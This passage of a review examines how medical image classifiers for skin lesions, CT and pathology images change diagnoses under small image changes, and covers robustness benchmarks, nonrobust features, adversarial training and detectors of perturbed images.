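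The detailed figures appear in Haggenmüller (2023), in *The Skin Classification Project*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the article. For the design called ResNet50, a single edit reversed between 3.5% and 12.2% of diagnoses, depending on the edit. The other two designs were somewhat more stable. ResNet50's diagnostic probability moved by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points on average. These are means, and they are well above the median of 1.4 points that Young and colleagues found, as one would expect if most edits do little and a few do a lot. (The networks and images also differed.)

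These reversals barely affected average performance. The AUROC was about 0.9 on the original images and similar on each of the 11 edited copies. A reversal can correct a mistake as well as cause one, so the two effects can cancel out. A manufacturer that reported only the AUROC on edited images could conclude that the edits were harmless, even if one diagnosis in ten had changed.

*Exploring dermoscopic structures for melanoma lesions' classification* (Malik, Yousaf and colleagues, 2024) credits the range of 3.5% to 12.2% to Argenziano and colleagues, but the figures come from Maron and colleagues. It also describes the result as a significant reduction in accuracy, which the nearly unchanged AUROC does not support. The range applies to edited images and one network design, so it does not measure how often a second photograph changes the diagnosis.

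To test the networks on real photographs, Maron and colleagues used lesions with at least two dermoscopic images. Some images of the same lesion looked very different, for instance when the zoom differed by more than 50%, so two people grouped the ones that looked alike. The networks were less stable on these photographs than under single edits, but more stable than under combined edits. The researchers acknowledge that the grouping was subjective and that a different grouping could change the result.

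A few pairs of photographs received opposite diagnoses from every version of the networks, including those the researchers had modified to make them more stable. Some of these pairs look almost identical. Maron and colleagues point out that a doctor could hardly work out how to photograph such a lesion "correctly".

Young and colleagues also had repeat photographs of 79 lesions from their teledermatology test set. The classifier gave conflicting diagnoses for 24 of them (30%), about twice the rate for edited photographs. This is the highest such rate here, but it probably overstates how often nearly identical images get conflicting diagnoses. Although each lesion's photographs came from a single clinic visit, doctors normally vary the angle and magnification to show different aspects of a lesion, so some photographs contained information that others lacked.

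Other networks have the same weakness. In *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, Maron, Schlager and colleagues (2021) tested four networks on degraded or slightly altered images, and all four were susceptible to the changes.

### Whether averaging several images helps

If a diagnosis depends on incidental details of the photograph, an obvious remedy is to classify several images and average the probabilities. The easiest way to do this is with altered copies of one photograph, a method called test-time augmentation. Young and colleagues found that it did not improve their classifier's AUROC, but the classifier already averaged five networks, so there may have been little to gain from more averaging.

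Maron and colleagues had more success by averaging predictions over eight copies of an image, each flipped and zoomed into a corner. This improved both the AUROC and the stability of all three network designs, but the gains were much smaller on real repeat photographs than on edited images.

*Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification* (Hekler, Maron and colleagues, 2023) tested whether real photographs work better than altered copies. Dermatologists at eight German university hospitals photographed 656 suspicious lesions six times each, randomly varying the angle, position and lighting mode of the dermatoscope. Pathologists later identified 293 of the lesions as melanomas and 363 as moles. The researchers had trained their network on public images from elsewhere, so the test resembled a hospital's first use of new software.

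The AUROC for telling melanomas from moles was 0.905 with one photograph per lesion. Adding five altered copies raised it to 0.929, and adding the five other real photographs instead raised it to 0.930, so the copies helped about as much as the photographs.

Hekler and colleagues measured stability by the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that a lesion received across a series of images. For a series of three single photographs, the average gap was 0.149. When each of the three outputs was itself an average over two real photographs, the gap fell to 0.115. This is close to the 0.105 expected if chance differences between photographs were independent, since averaging two of them should then reduce the gap by a factor of about √2. Averaging over altered copies instead produced a larger gap than no averaging.

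A likely reason is that every copy has the same faults as the original. If a reflection covers part of a mole, it covers the same part in every rotated copy, whereas a new photograph may avoid it. Averaging the copies can smooth out the effect of rotation but not the effect of the particular photograph used. This does not explain why the copies made stability slightly worse, which surprised the researchers.

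A clinic that can spare a minute should therefore take more photographs and look at each output as well as the average. Probabilities of 0.05 and 0.65 average to 0.35, and so do 0.34 and 0.36, but only the first pair would give a doctor reason to suspect that the photograph had affected the diagnosis.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

Counting reversals requires a decision about which changes to include. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, use a measure that makes the choice explicit. Probabilistic robustness is the share of random changes, drawn from a stated distribution, that leave a classifier's output intact. In symbols, for an image x, a classifier f and a largest allowed change γ,

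R(x, γ) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ random and ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

If 940 out of 1,000 random changes to an image leave the output unchanged, the image's probabilistic robustness is about 0.94. This image would still fail a test against attacks, which checks only whether any change within the bound alters the output.

Zhang and colleagues describe R as the probability that the output stays the same, but y in their formula is the correct label. The formula matches the description only if the classifier was right about the original image. A classifier that called a particular melanoma benign under every change would be perfectly stable on that image but would score zero. The published scores therefore mix instability with ordinary error.

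Zhang and colleagues tested two networks on PathMNIST, a MedMNIST v2 dataset of bowel tissue images in nine categories. The smaller network, ResNet-18, classified 90.7% of the unaltered images correctly. The table gives probabilistic robustness under some of the changes they tried.

| Change | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Lower brightness | 76.8% | 77.0% |
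| Higher brightness | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |

If these averages cover the whole test set, motion blur turned at least half of ResNet-18's answers from right to wrong. ResNet-50 was more accurate on unaltered images but not consistently more robust, so a buyer could not use that accuracy to choose the more stable network. The effects would probably be smaller in a real laboratory, because images in this collection are usually only 28 by 28 pixels, so blurring removes much of their detail.

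Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, tested larger general-purpose systems with a benchmark of 40 kinds of image change. Twelve, such as noise, blur and rotation, apply to any image. The other 28 imitate faults of particular equipment, such as the streaks that metal implants cause in CT scans. They adjusted each change to five levels of severity using structural similarity, a measure on which 1 means two images are identical. The mildest level lies between 0.90 and 0.98 and the harshest between 0.50 and 0.59, where the damage would normally be obvious.

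Cui and colleagues tested five vision-language models on questions about medical images. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on unaltered images, 67.0%, but its accuracy fell by 36.1 percentage points when the images changed. GPT-4o mini started at 50.0% and fell by about 6 points, while MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, fell by only 3.1. The Gemini figure needs some caution because the paper also reports an average loss of about 8 points on this task for the most damaging kinds of change, which is too low if that average includes Gemini. Both general-purpose models are now old.

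The largest losses among the medical models came on a different task, drawing a box around a named feature in the image. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, and its successor MedGemma 1.5's fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. The researchers had adapted both models to this task with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. In separate tests on outlining organs and lesions, models adapted with LoRA lost about twice as much overlap with the correct outline as models whose weights were all retrained.

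These losses of accuracy set only a lower limit on the number of answers that changed. When MedGemma loses 3.1 points, at least 3.1% of its answers have gone from right to wrong, but more may have done so and been offset by answers that went from wrong to right. The harshest levels also test something other than instability, because a scan may be too degraded for even a radiologist to read. A wrong answer is then unsurprising, and it would be better for the software to abstain.

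### Evidence from products on sale

Nearly all of these results concern research networks. There is much less evidence on products in clinical use, and the best of it again comes from dermatology.

In a conference poster from Heidelberg, *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial classifier certified as a medical device in the EU. They took 2,744 dermoscopic images of 385 lesions with the manufacturer's camera system, rotating the camera in steps of 90 degrees, switching between two zoom levels and sometimes just repeating the photograph. On the first image of each lesion, the software had a sensitivity of 91.9%, a specificity of 87.8% and an AUROC of 0.947.

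The diagnosis changed between images of the same lesion with a probability of 7.5%. The malignancy score, which runs from 0 to 1, moved by 0.102 on average. Agreement was highest when the researchers repeated the photograph without changing anything else, but even then the diagnosis sometimes changed.

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the software is highly robust, mainly because the intraclass correlation was 0.872. This measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between lesions rather than between images of the same lesion, and 0.872 is high. But the correlation depends mostly on clear cases that score near 0 or 1 every time, so it offers little reassurance to a patient whose diagnosis depends on which image the doctor took. The researchers recommend that doctors use the software only to support their own assessment. The test conditions were also favourable,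 with one hospital and one standardised camera, so diagnoses could well change between images more often in everyday practice.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many errors a second photograph would help detect. The sensitivity and specificity imply that the software was wrong about 44 of the 385 lesions on the first image. If 7.5% of pairs conflict, about 29 lesions would receive conflicting diagnoses. If the software makes errors at the same rate on the second image, the first diagnosis would be wrong in about half of these lesions, which would account for 14 or 15 of the 44 errors.

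So a second photograph would expose about a third of the errors, and the software would repeat the other two-thirds. Half of the warnings would concern lesions that it had diagnosed correctly the first time. The check is still useful because it requires only one more photograph.

Researchers in Basel took a similar approach with two commercial classifiers. They photographed each of 116 lesions on the torso five times in a row, according to the ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions*, which holds the images. Under the study protocol, doctors removed a lesion if they suspected melanoma themselves or if the software gave two consecutive high risk scores, so a single high score was only provisional.

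Medical device incident reports are a poor way to count how often a small image change reverses a diagnosis. A clinic that takes one photograph gets one diagnosis, and nobody learns whether a second photograph would have produced the opposite one. If the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, the report will describe a missed melanoma or an unnecessary biopsy, whether or not the output was unstable.

Regulators ask manufacturers about robustness in general terms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical software in January 2025. Its expectations include validation across representative populations and monitoring after sale, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *AI as health care*. In February 2026, the final version was still on the FDA's lower-priority list of planned guidance. The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations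 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) covers updates that a manufacturer plans in advance, which matter because retraining can change which images a classifier gets wrong. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies and, where appropriate, to have protection against adversarial examples, but the Act sets no maximum rate of reversed diagnoses. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules apply to AI medical devices that need outside assessment from 2 August 2027, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to allow a delay until August 2028.

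### What ordinary changes miss

A classifier can pass every random test and still be easy to attack. The linear classifier with 150,528 inputs has a probabilistic robustness of practically 100% to random noise of two brightness levels, yet a computed perturbation of the same size reverses its diagnosis. Bortsova and colleagues found a similar contrast between computed and shuffled perturbations in trained networks.

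If N random changes produce no reversal, a tester can be 95% confident that the true reversal rate is below about 3/N, so 10,000 tests without a reversal put it below about 0.03%. This is good evidence about accidental changes, provided that the random changes resemble those in the clinic. More random tests would still give no evidence about an attacker, who does not choose changes at random.

Computed perturbations also tend to change the output more than ordinary changes do. Moleanalyzer-Pro's score moved by about 0.1 on average between images of the same lesion, which mostly affects lesions near the threshold. Sending borderline cases to a doctor could therefore catch many accidental reversals, but not an attack like the one on the mole.

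A search for the worst perturbation within a small pixel bound can miss ordinary changes to a photograph. Suppose a pale patch of skin has a brightness of 180 and the mole beside it has a brightness of 60. Shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel changes the values along a sharp edge between them by 120 levels, which is 60 times a bound of two levels. A classifier could be stable under every perturbation within that bound and still reverse its diagnosis when the camera moves slightly.

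Edits are practical to test because there are few ways to vary them. A tester can try every combination of 360 angles, 20 brightness levels and 20 contrast levels with 144,000 images per lesion, which is feasible for a small set of lesions. Attackers need the gradient because they cannot try every combination of raising and lowering 150,528 pixel values. But real photographs also differ in focus, reflections, stray hairs and how hard the dermatoscope presses on the skin. The edits include none of these differences, so a classifier that passes every test may still change its diagnosis on the next photograph.

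## Experiments on what causes the instability and how far training removes it

Something in ordinary training must leave real networks with the same weakness as the invented linear classifier. Networks may have learned chance patterns in their training images, in which case better training should remove the weakness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that networks use "nonrobust features", patterns that really do predict the right answer but that people cannot see and a tiny perturbation can reverse. If they are right, removing the weakness also means giving up useful information.

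### Useful patterns that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a skin classifier, let the label y be +1 for a melanoma and −1 for a mole. A feature is useful if its sign tends to match the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over all images. The feature is also robust if the match survives the worst perturbation δ that the bound allows for each image:

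E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is nonrobust if it fails this second test, even with γ = 0.

Suppose the width of the dark area has an average match of 0.6 with the label, and no perturbation within the bound can shift that match by more than 0.05. The match stays at 0.55 or above, so this feature is robust. A faint texture has a better match, 0.8, but a perturbation can shift it by 3 in either direction. In the worst case, its match falls to 0.8 − 3 = −2.2, and the texture indicates the wrong diagnosis. Ordinary training only reduces the error on unaltered images, so it does not penalize the texture for this instability and may well give it more weight than the width.

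### The relabelling experiment

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues needed training images in which nothing visible predicted the label. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and ships, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network on the ordinary photographs.
2. For each training photograph, draw a class at random and compute a small perturbation that makes the network give that class.
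3. Relabel the photograph with the drawn class. A picture that still looks like a cat may now have the label "dog".
4. Train a new network on the relabelled photographs alone.
5. Test the new network on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with random labels, and only the perturbations match the labels. The second network, trained on this set, classified 63.3% of real photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing. If the perturbations were only quirks of the first network, the second would have learned those quirks and done no better than guessing.

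The researchers also ran a harder version in which each class had a fixed replacement label, such as "dog" for every cat. Visible features then predicted the wrong answer throughout training. The new network still classified 43.7% of the untouched photographs correctly.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, noted that a perturbation towards "dog" may also very slightly strengthen visible dog-like features. With random labels, the other visible features are unrelated to the label, so a new network can learn from this slight change. Goh trained a simple linear classifier on ten features known to be robust. It reached 23.5% on the random-label version but only 6.8% on the harder, fixed-target version, which is worse than guessing. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that matches the score Ilyas and colleagues report for a different dataset. Their CIFAR-10 score is 63.3%.) Leakage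 therefore explains part of the random-label result but not the fixed-target result.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network briefly, had it label the 50,000 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, leaving the photographs unaltered and keeping the wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on correctly labelled photographs. In another test, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a second network trained only on the labelled clothing classified real digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on what the first network has learned, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of this.

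Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this is close to their own claim, because the second network can learn something useful from the first only if the first network's perturbations contain something useful. Their argument seems right, and an experiment by a third critic supports it.

### Other sources of instability

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, computed perturbations that misled one network but left ten similar networks unaffected. Only 0.8% of these perturbations transferred to a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with them, the new network classified only 2.5% of untouched photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% with PGD. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this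 and say they never meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature.

The contrast helps explain the black-box attacks on medical classifiers. Unlike a perturbation that exploits one network's quirk, a perturbation that reverses a useful pattern works on any network that has learned that pattern. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs and found that the first network's adversarial examples most often misled the designs that learned most from the fixed-target images.

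Wrong labels are another possible cause. Nakkiran built a trivial task of telling nearly black images from nearly white ones, and gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand very large perturbations. But when he trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 reversed almost every answer. Stopping the training early gave a stable network. Medical labels also contain errors, since pathologists sometimes disagree about melanomas. These errors could cause some of the instability of skin classifiers, but nobody in these studies measured how much.

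In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute the instability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. But if one feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 99 others, an attacker who raises all 99 by 0.1 raises that feature by 99 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5.

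In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with only 20 units, more superposition (overlap between the features' representations) generally made the network easier to attack, and training against attacks reduced the superposition. In a real 18-layer image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether this training reduced superposition, and they had to measure it indirectly. They write that researchers still have no consensus on the basic mechanism behind the instability. Superposition and nonrobust features could both play a role, because the overlapping features may themselves be useful ones.

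### The same experiment on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five MedMNIST collections, covering bowel tissue, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and limited perturbations to 4/255, or four brightness levels. They trained every network from scratch because a pretrained network would have brought in features learned from other images.

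All five networks trained only on the relabelled images scored well above chance. Their balanced accuracy was 59.24% on the tissue images (PathMNIST), where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so a common diagnosis doesn't dominate the result.

To a radiologist, the relabelled X-rays would look like ordinary X-rays with unrelated labels. A network trained on them still detected pneumonia in untouched X-rays nearly as well as a network trained to rely on robust features, which scored 83.68%.

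Goh's objection applies here because Mouton and colleagues used only random targets. Some of the 59.24% and 81.62% accuracy could come from faint traces of visible features. Repeating the experiment with fixed targets would show how much, and the results on everyday photographs suggest that a good part of the accuracy would remain.

### Training a network against its own attacker

If ordinary training ignores the difference between robust and nonrobust features, a natural remedy is to show the network perturbed images during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this adversarial training as a single problem:

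min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ within the bound that gives the highest loss for the current weights θ. The outer part is training, which searches for weights that make this highest loss small. For each batch of images, the program runs several steps of PGD on every image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The attack has to be recomputed each time because the harmful perturbations change with the weights. With ten PGD steps, training takes about ten times as much computation as it would without the attack.

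If the inner part found the true maximum loss and that loss were small for every image, no perturbation within the bound could reverse a diagnosis. PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and always reached similar losses, which suggests that gradient-based attacks will rarely find anything much worse. This result is not a certificate, which is a proof for one image that no allowed perturbation changes the output. They also found that a network needs many more weights to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images, which is consistent with a later proof that networks of a fixed size can be accurate only by being unstable.

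Mouton and colleagues used a variant called TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that some perturbation within the bound would reverse. Each image in this second group therefore belongs to a conflicting pair. The loss has one term for each part:

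L = CE(y, f(x)) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ*) )

CE is the usual training loss on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they are identical. δ* is the worst perturbation that PGD finds, and β is the weight given to stability, which Mouton and colleagues set to 5.

In the linear example, the benign mole's probability of malignancy rose from 0.01 to 0.999. The first term is 0.01 because the original diagnosis was correct. The divergence is about 6.8, so with β = 5 the second term is about 34. Training therefore changes the weights almost entirely to bring the two outputs together.

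The second term doesn't include the correct label. If a network classifies a melanoma as benign both with and without the perturbation, this term is close to zero, and only the first term pushes the network towards the right answer. The second term therefore rewards agreement even when both outputs are wrong, and a high β can produce a network that gives the same wrong output more consistently.

### The price in accuracy

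The table shows balanced accuracy for the two collections on which Mouton and colleagues give the fullest comparison. The corrupted images come from MedMNIST-C, which applies changes such as blur, noise, altered contrast and file compression. The attack is AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attack methods, with the same bound of 4/255.

| Images and training | Untouched | Corrupted | Attacked |
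|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue, ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | about 0% |
| Bowel tissue, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | about 0% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Across all five collections, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from near zero to between 57% and 74%. It lowered accuracy on untouched images by 2 to 12 points.

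The attack could still reverse many correct diagnoses after adversarial training. On the tissue images, accuracy fell from 76.08% without the attack to 57.45% with it, so the natural error was 23.9% and the boundary error was at least 18.6%. The drop in accuracy was smallest for the organ slices, at 5.8 points. Adversarial training considerably reduced the number of conflicting pairs, but it also roughly doubled the errors on untouched tissue images.

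Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many images are altered. If attackers perturb a share q of a laboratory's tissue images, the ordinary network's accuracy is 88.55% × (1 − q), and the adversarially trained network's is 76.08% × (1 − q) + 57.45% × q. The two are equal when q is about 18%, and below that the ordinary network gives more correct diagnoses overall. The same calculation for corrupted images gives a break-even point of 37% for tissue and 24% for retinal scans, but a laboratory with that many badly degraded images would benefit more from fixing its scanner. These calculations count all errors equally, whereas a hospital may reasonably fear a deliberate false diagnosis more than an accidental one.

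Mouton and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' collapse on corrupted images to their use of nonrobust features. Networks trained only on nonrobust features suffered similar losses on most collections. On chest X-rays, however, the network trained only on nonrobust features also did well on corrupted images, and adversarial training did not give the best result. So a feature that a computed perturbation easily reverses can still be useful under ordinary blur and noise. Adversarial training also changes more than which features the network uses, because it exposes the network to a much greater variety of images. Training directly on blurred and noisy images might have given the same protection with fewer drawbacks, but the researchers say they did not try this.

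### A CT study that found no loss

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) report a better outcome in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*. A model observer is a program that replaces a human reader when a hospital tests its scanner settings. If it can still find faint objects at a lower radiation dose, the hospital can consider using that dose for patients.

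The images show a phantom, a block of plastic with cylindrical inserts 3 to 7 mm wide that are only slightly brighter or darker than their surroundings. Human observers rated each image from 0 (no insert) to 3 (certainly an insert) and marked where they saw an insert. The researchers trained a network on 30,000 such images, each 256 by 256 pixels, to predict the rating and the marked position.

Before adversarial training, an attack that searches for the smallest effective perturbation changed the rating in 52% of cases. Adversarial training on the rating task cut this to 7%, and training on both the rating and position tasks cut it to 13%. Balli and colleagues checked for a loss of performance using the area under the localization ROC curve, which is like the AUROC but counts a detection only if the program also finds the right place. This area did not change significantly.

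The 7% probably makes the network look more stable than it is. This attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so in principle it should succeed on any image where a cruder attack does. But the single-step gradient attack succeeded on about 60% of images at a strength of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, so the more elaborate attack must have missed many perturbations that would have worked. At strengths up to about 0.01, the single-step attack almost never succeeded, which is better evidence of real improvement, although Balli and colleagues did not test the network with PGD or AutoAttack. An attack could also count as a success if it only moved the rating from 2 to 3, a much smaller failure than turning a benign mole into a melanoma.

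### Why the cost differs

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the task. Finding a disc in uniform plastic is simpler than sorting nine kinds of tissue, and a network that can do nearly all of its task with robust features loses little accuracy by giving up the others. Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast in 2019. When they increased the weight on stability fiftyfold, accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 99.4% to 99.2% for handwritten digits, but from 91.3% to 81.7% for CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. They also suggest that accuracy fell less on the digits because they are easier to classify.

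The CIFAR-10 figures also show that a developer can reduce the loss of accuracy by setting the weight lower and accepting less stability. Accuracy also depends on the bound. When Mouton and colleagues doubled it to 8/255, their adversarially trained networks became slightly less accurate on all five collections.

A bound can even be too large for the task. Zhang and colleagues show that accuracy and stability can conflict by dividing a line into narrow stripes that alternate between two classes, each stripe as wide as the bound. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered points but fails on every point under attack, because a perturbation can always reach the next stripe. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time in both cases. But a point that moves into the next stripe belongs to the other class, so the perfect classifier's new answer is correct. In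 medicine, the same problem would arise if the bound were large enough to erase a tiny calcification from a mammogram, because training a network to ignore that change would train it to miss the disease.

The CT study's measure may miss some of the loss in performance, since an area under a curve can stay the same while many individual ratings change, as it did for edited skin photographs. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Mouton and colleagues repeated their comparison with the AUROC and found the same general pattern.

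The training method also affects accuracy. Networks usually contain normalization layers, which rescale signals using the average and spread of each batch of images. Perturbed images have different averages from unaltered ones, so mixing the two can distort the scaling for both. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) reports that diagnostic networks with separate normalization layers for the two kinds of image did not differ significantly from ordinary networks in AUROC, sensitivity or specificity, even with fairly small training sets. Some of the 12 points lost on tissue images may therefore come from the training method rather than the loss of nonrobust features.

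The medical results are also narrow. A 32-by-32-pixel image has lost most of the fine detail a pathologist would use, and perhaps many robust features with it, in which case adversarial training could reduce accuracy less at full resolution. But a full-size image also gives an attacker more pixels to change. Mouton and colleagues tested only one design of convolutional network, a type that builds up its output from small patches of the image. They expect newer designs and larger images to behave similarly but have not checked. Their corruptions are also artificial, and images from a different hospital would better test whether robust features remain reliable in practice.

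### Why nonrobust features make errors hard to detect

Suppose a network correctly classifies a mole as benign because of a faint texture found in nearly every benign mole in its training set. An attacker changes the texture to one found in nearly every melanoma, and the network classifies the mole as malignant. Both outputs rely on textures that usually indicated the correct diagnosis in training, so the texture alone doesn't show that the second output is wrong.

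A doctor can't check this by looking at the image, because the texture is invisible. Software that highlights the influential parts of an image does not help much either. For a CT slice of a kidney, Mouton and colleagues found that the highlights for an ordinary network looked almost like noise and changed markedly after a perturbation, while those for an adversarially trained network stayed on the relevant anatomy. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network depends on nonrobust features, no explanation can both make sense to people and be faithful to what the network does.

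The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues against dismissing a diagnosis based on such features as worthless, because the features help to predict labels for natural images and are not just noise in one training set. People may fail to recognise them only because human eyesight is too coarse, or because the pattern is spread too thinly across the image. On this view, the network may be using a real regularity that no human can check.

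Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that nonrobust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They trained networks on robust or nonrobust features with four methods, three of which learn from images without labels, for example by filling in missing patches. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the performance of the original images under every method. Nonrobust features did well with ordinary labelled training but kept only 31% under the worst of the other three methods.

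For a hospital, the two positions differ less than they seem to. A texture could predict melanoma very well in one collection because it reflects how melanoma cells scatter light, or because the clinic that treated most of the melanomas used a particular camera. Accuracy on test images from the same collection would be equally high in both cases. Testing the network on images from other clinics could separate the two explanations, but it would show only how reliable the texture is on average. A doctor would still not know whether somebody had reversed the texture in a particular patient's image.

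Software may be able to measure changes that people can't see. Balli and colleagues compared 93 numerical measures of their CT images before and after attack. Most barely changed, but one measure of texture rose by about 35% on average when a single-step attack on the rating succeeded. They calculated the rise by comparing each altered image with its original, which a clinic would not have.

A hospital could also run an adversarially trained network beside the ordinary one and treat disagreement as a warning. With the tissue classifiers that Mouton and colleagues trained, this would produce many false alarms. On untouched images, the ordinary network was 88.55% accurate and the adversarially trained one 76.08%, with every class counted equally. So on at least 12% of these images, weighted the same way, the ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one was wrong. A pathologist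 who always trusted the more stable, adversarially trained network when the two disagreed would replace all of those correct diagnoses with wrong ones.

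## Experiments with detectors that try to flag a perturbed image

Adversarial training makes diagnoses more stable, but it usually lowers accuracy, and small image changes can still reverse many of the diagnoses. Another approach is to keep the ordinary classifier and add a detector that rejects suspicious images before the classifier diagnoses them. Patients whose images are rejected still need a diagnosis. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) points out that detectors are meant to spot perturbed images in advance and do not make the diagnosis itself more robust.

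A detector's detection rate is the share of perturbed images it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of untouched images it flags. Many studies report only the AUROC, which here is the chance that the detector gives a random perturbed image a higher suspicion score than a random untouched one.

### How detectors work

The most obvious design is a second network trained to tell perturbed images from untouched ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested two such detectors, and both caught about 98% of perturbed handwritten digits. But on the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10, they caught 70% of the perturbed images while also flagging 40% of the untouched ones.

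Other detectors examine the classifier's activations, the numbers that its units pass from layer to layer. A perturbed mole may look ordinary and still produce unusual activations. One common measure, kernel density, compares them with those of the training images:

KD(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ exp( −‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

Here z(x) is the list of activations in a late layer, x₁ to x_N are training images with the diagnosis the classifier has just given, and σ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. If KD(x) is close to 0, hardly any training image with that diagnosis produced similar activations, and the detector flags the image. The Mahalanobis detector similarly measures how far the activations are from their average, in units of their usual spread.

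A third family of detectors alters the image slightly, for example with blur or random noise, runs the classifier again and compares the two outputs. This assumes that slight changes disrupt a computed perturbation more easily than the real signs of disease. Some detectors in this family instead switch off random units in the network, a technique called dropout.

### Why perturbed medical images stand out

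*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* reported that perturbed medical images are much easier to detect than perturbed photographs. The researchers used four attacks on classifiers of retinal, chest and skin images, and tested four detectors based on the classifiers' activations. The kernel density detector had an AUROC above 0.99 for every attack and image type. On photographs, such detectors often scored below 0.80 against some of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner had found that kernel density was useless on CIFAR-10, where it rated 80% of perturbed photographs as more normal than the originals.

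A detector that used distances between neighbouring images did less well, scoring only 0.65 on skin images altered by the fast gradient sign method. The skin test set had at most 107 images, and the researchers used only those that the classifier diagnosed correctly. A detector trained on one attack recognised the other three perfectly, but the researchers trained and tested it on altered copies of the same images, so this is weak evidence about new patients.

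Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, offer an explanation. In a network with two possible diagnoses, the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to activation zᵢ in the last layer before the scores is

(1 − p) · (wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

where p is the probability of the diagnosis that the attacker wants, and wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ are the weights connecting that activation to the correct and the wrong diagnosis. The weights are fixed and 1 − p is always positive, so the sign never changes. Every step of the attack therefore tends to push each activation the same way, even after the diagnosis has reversed, until the activations are far outside the normal range.

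This applies to photographs too, but Yao and colleagues could push the activations of medical images further. That makes ordinary attacks on medical images easier to detect, but it also gives attackers more room to disguise them.

### The noise test of 2026

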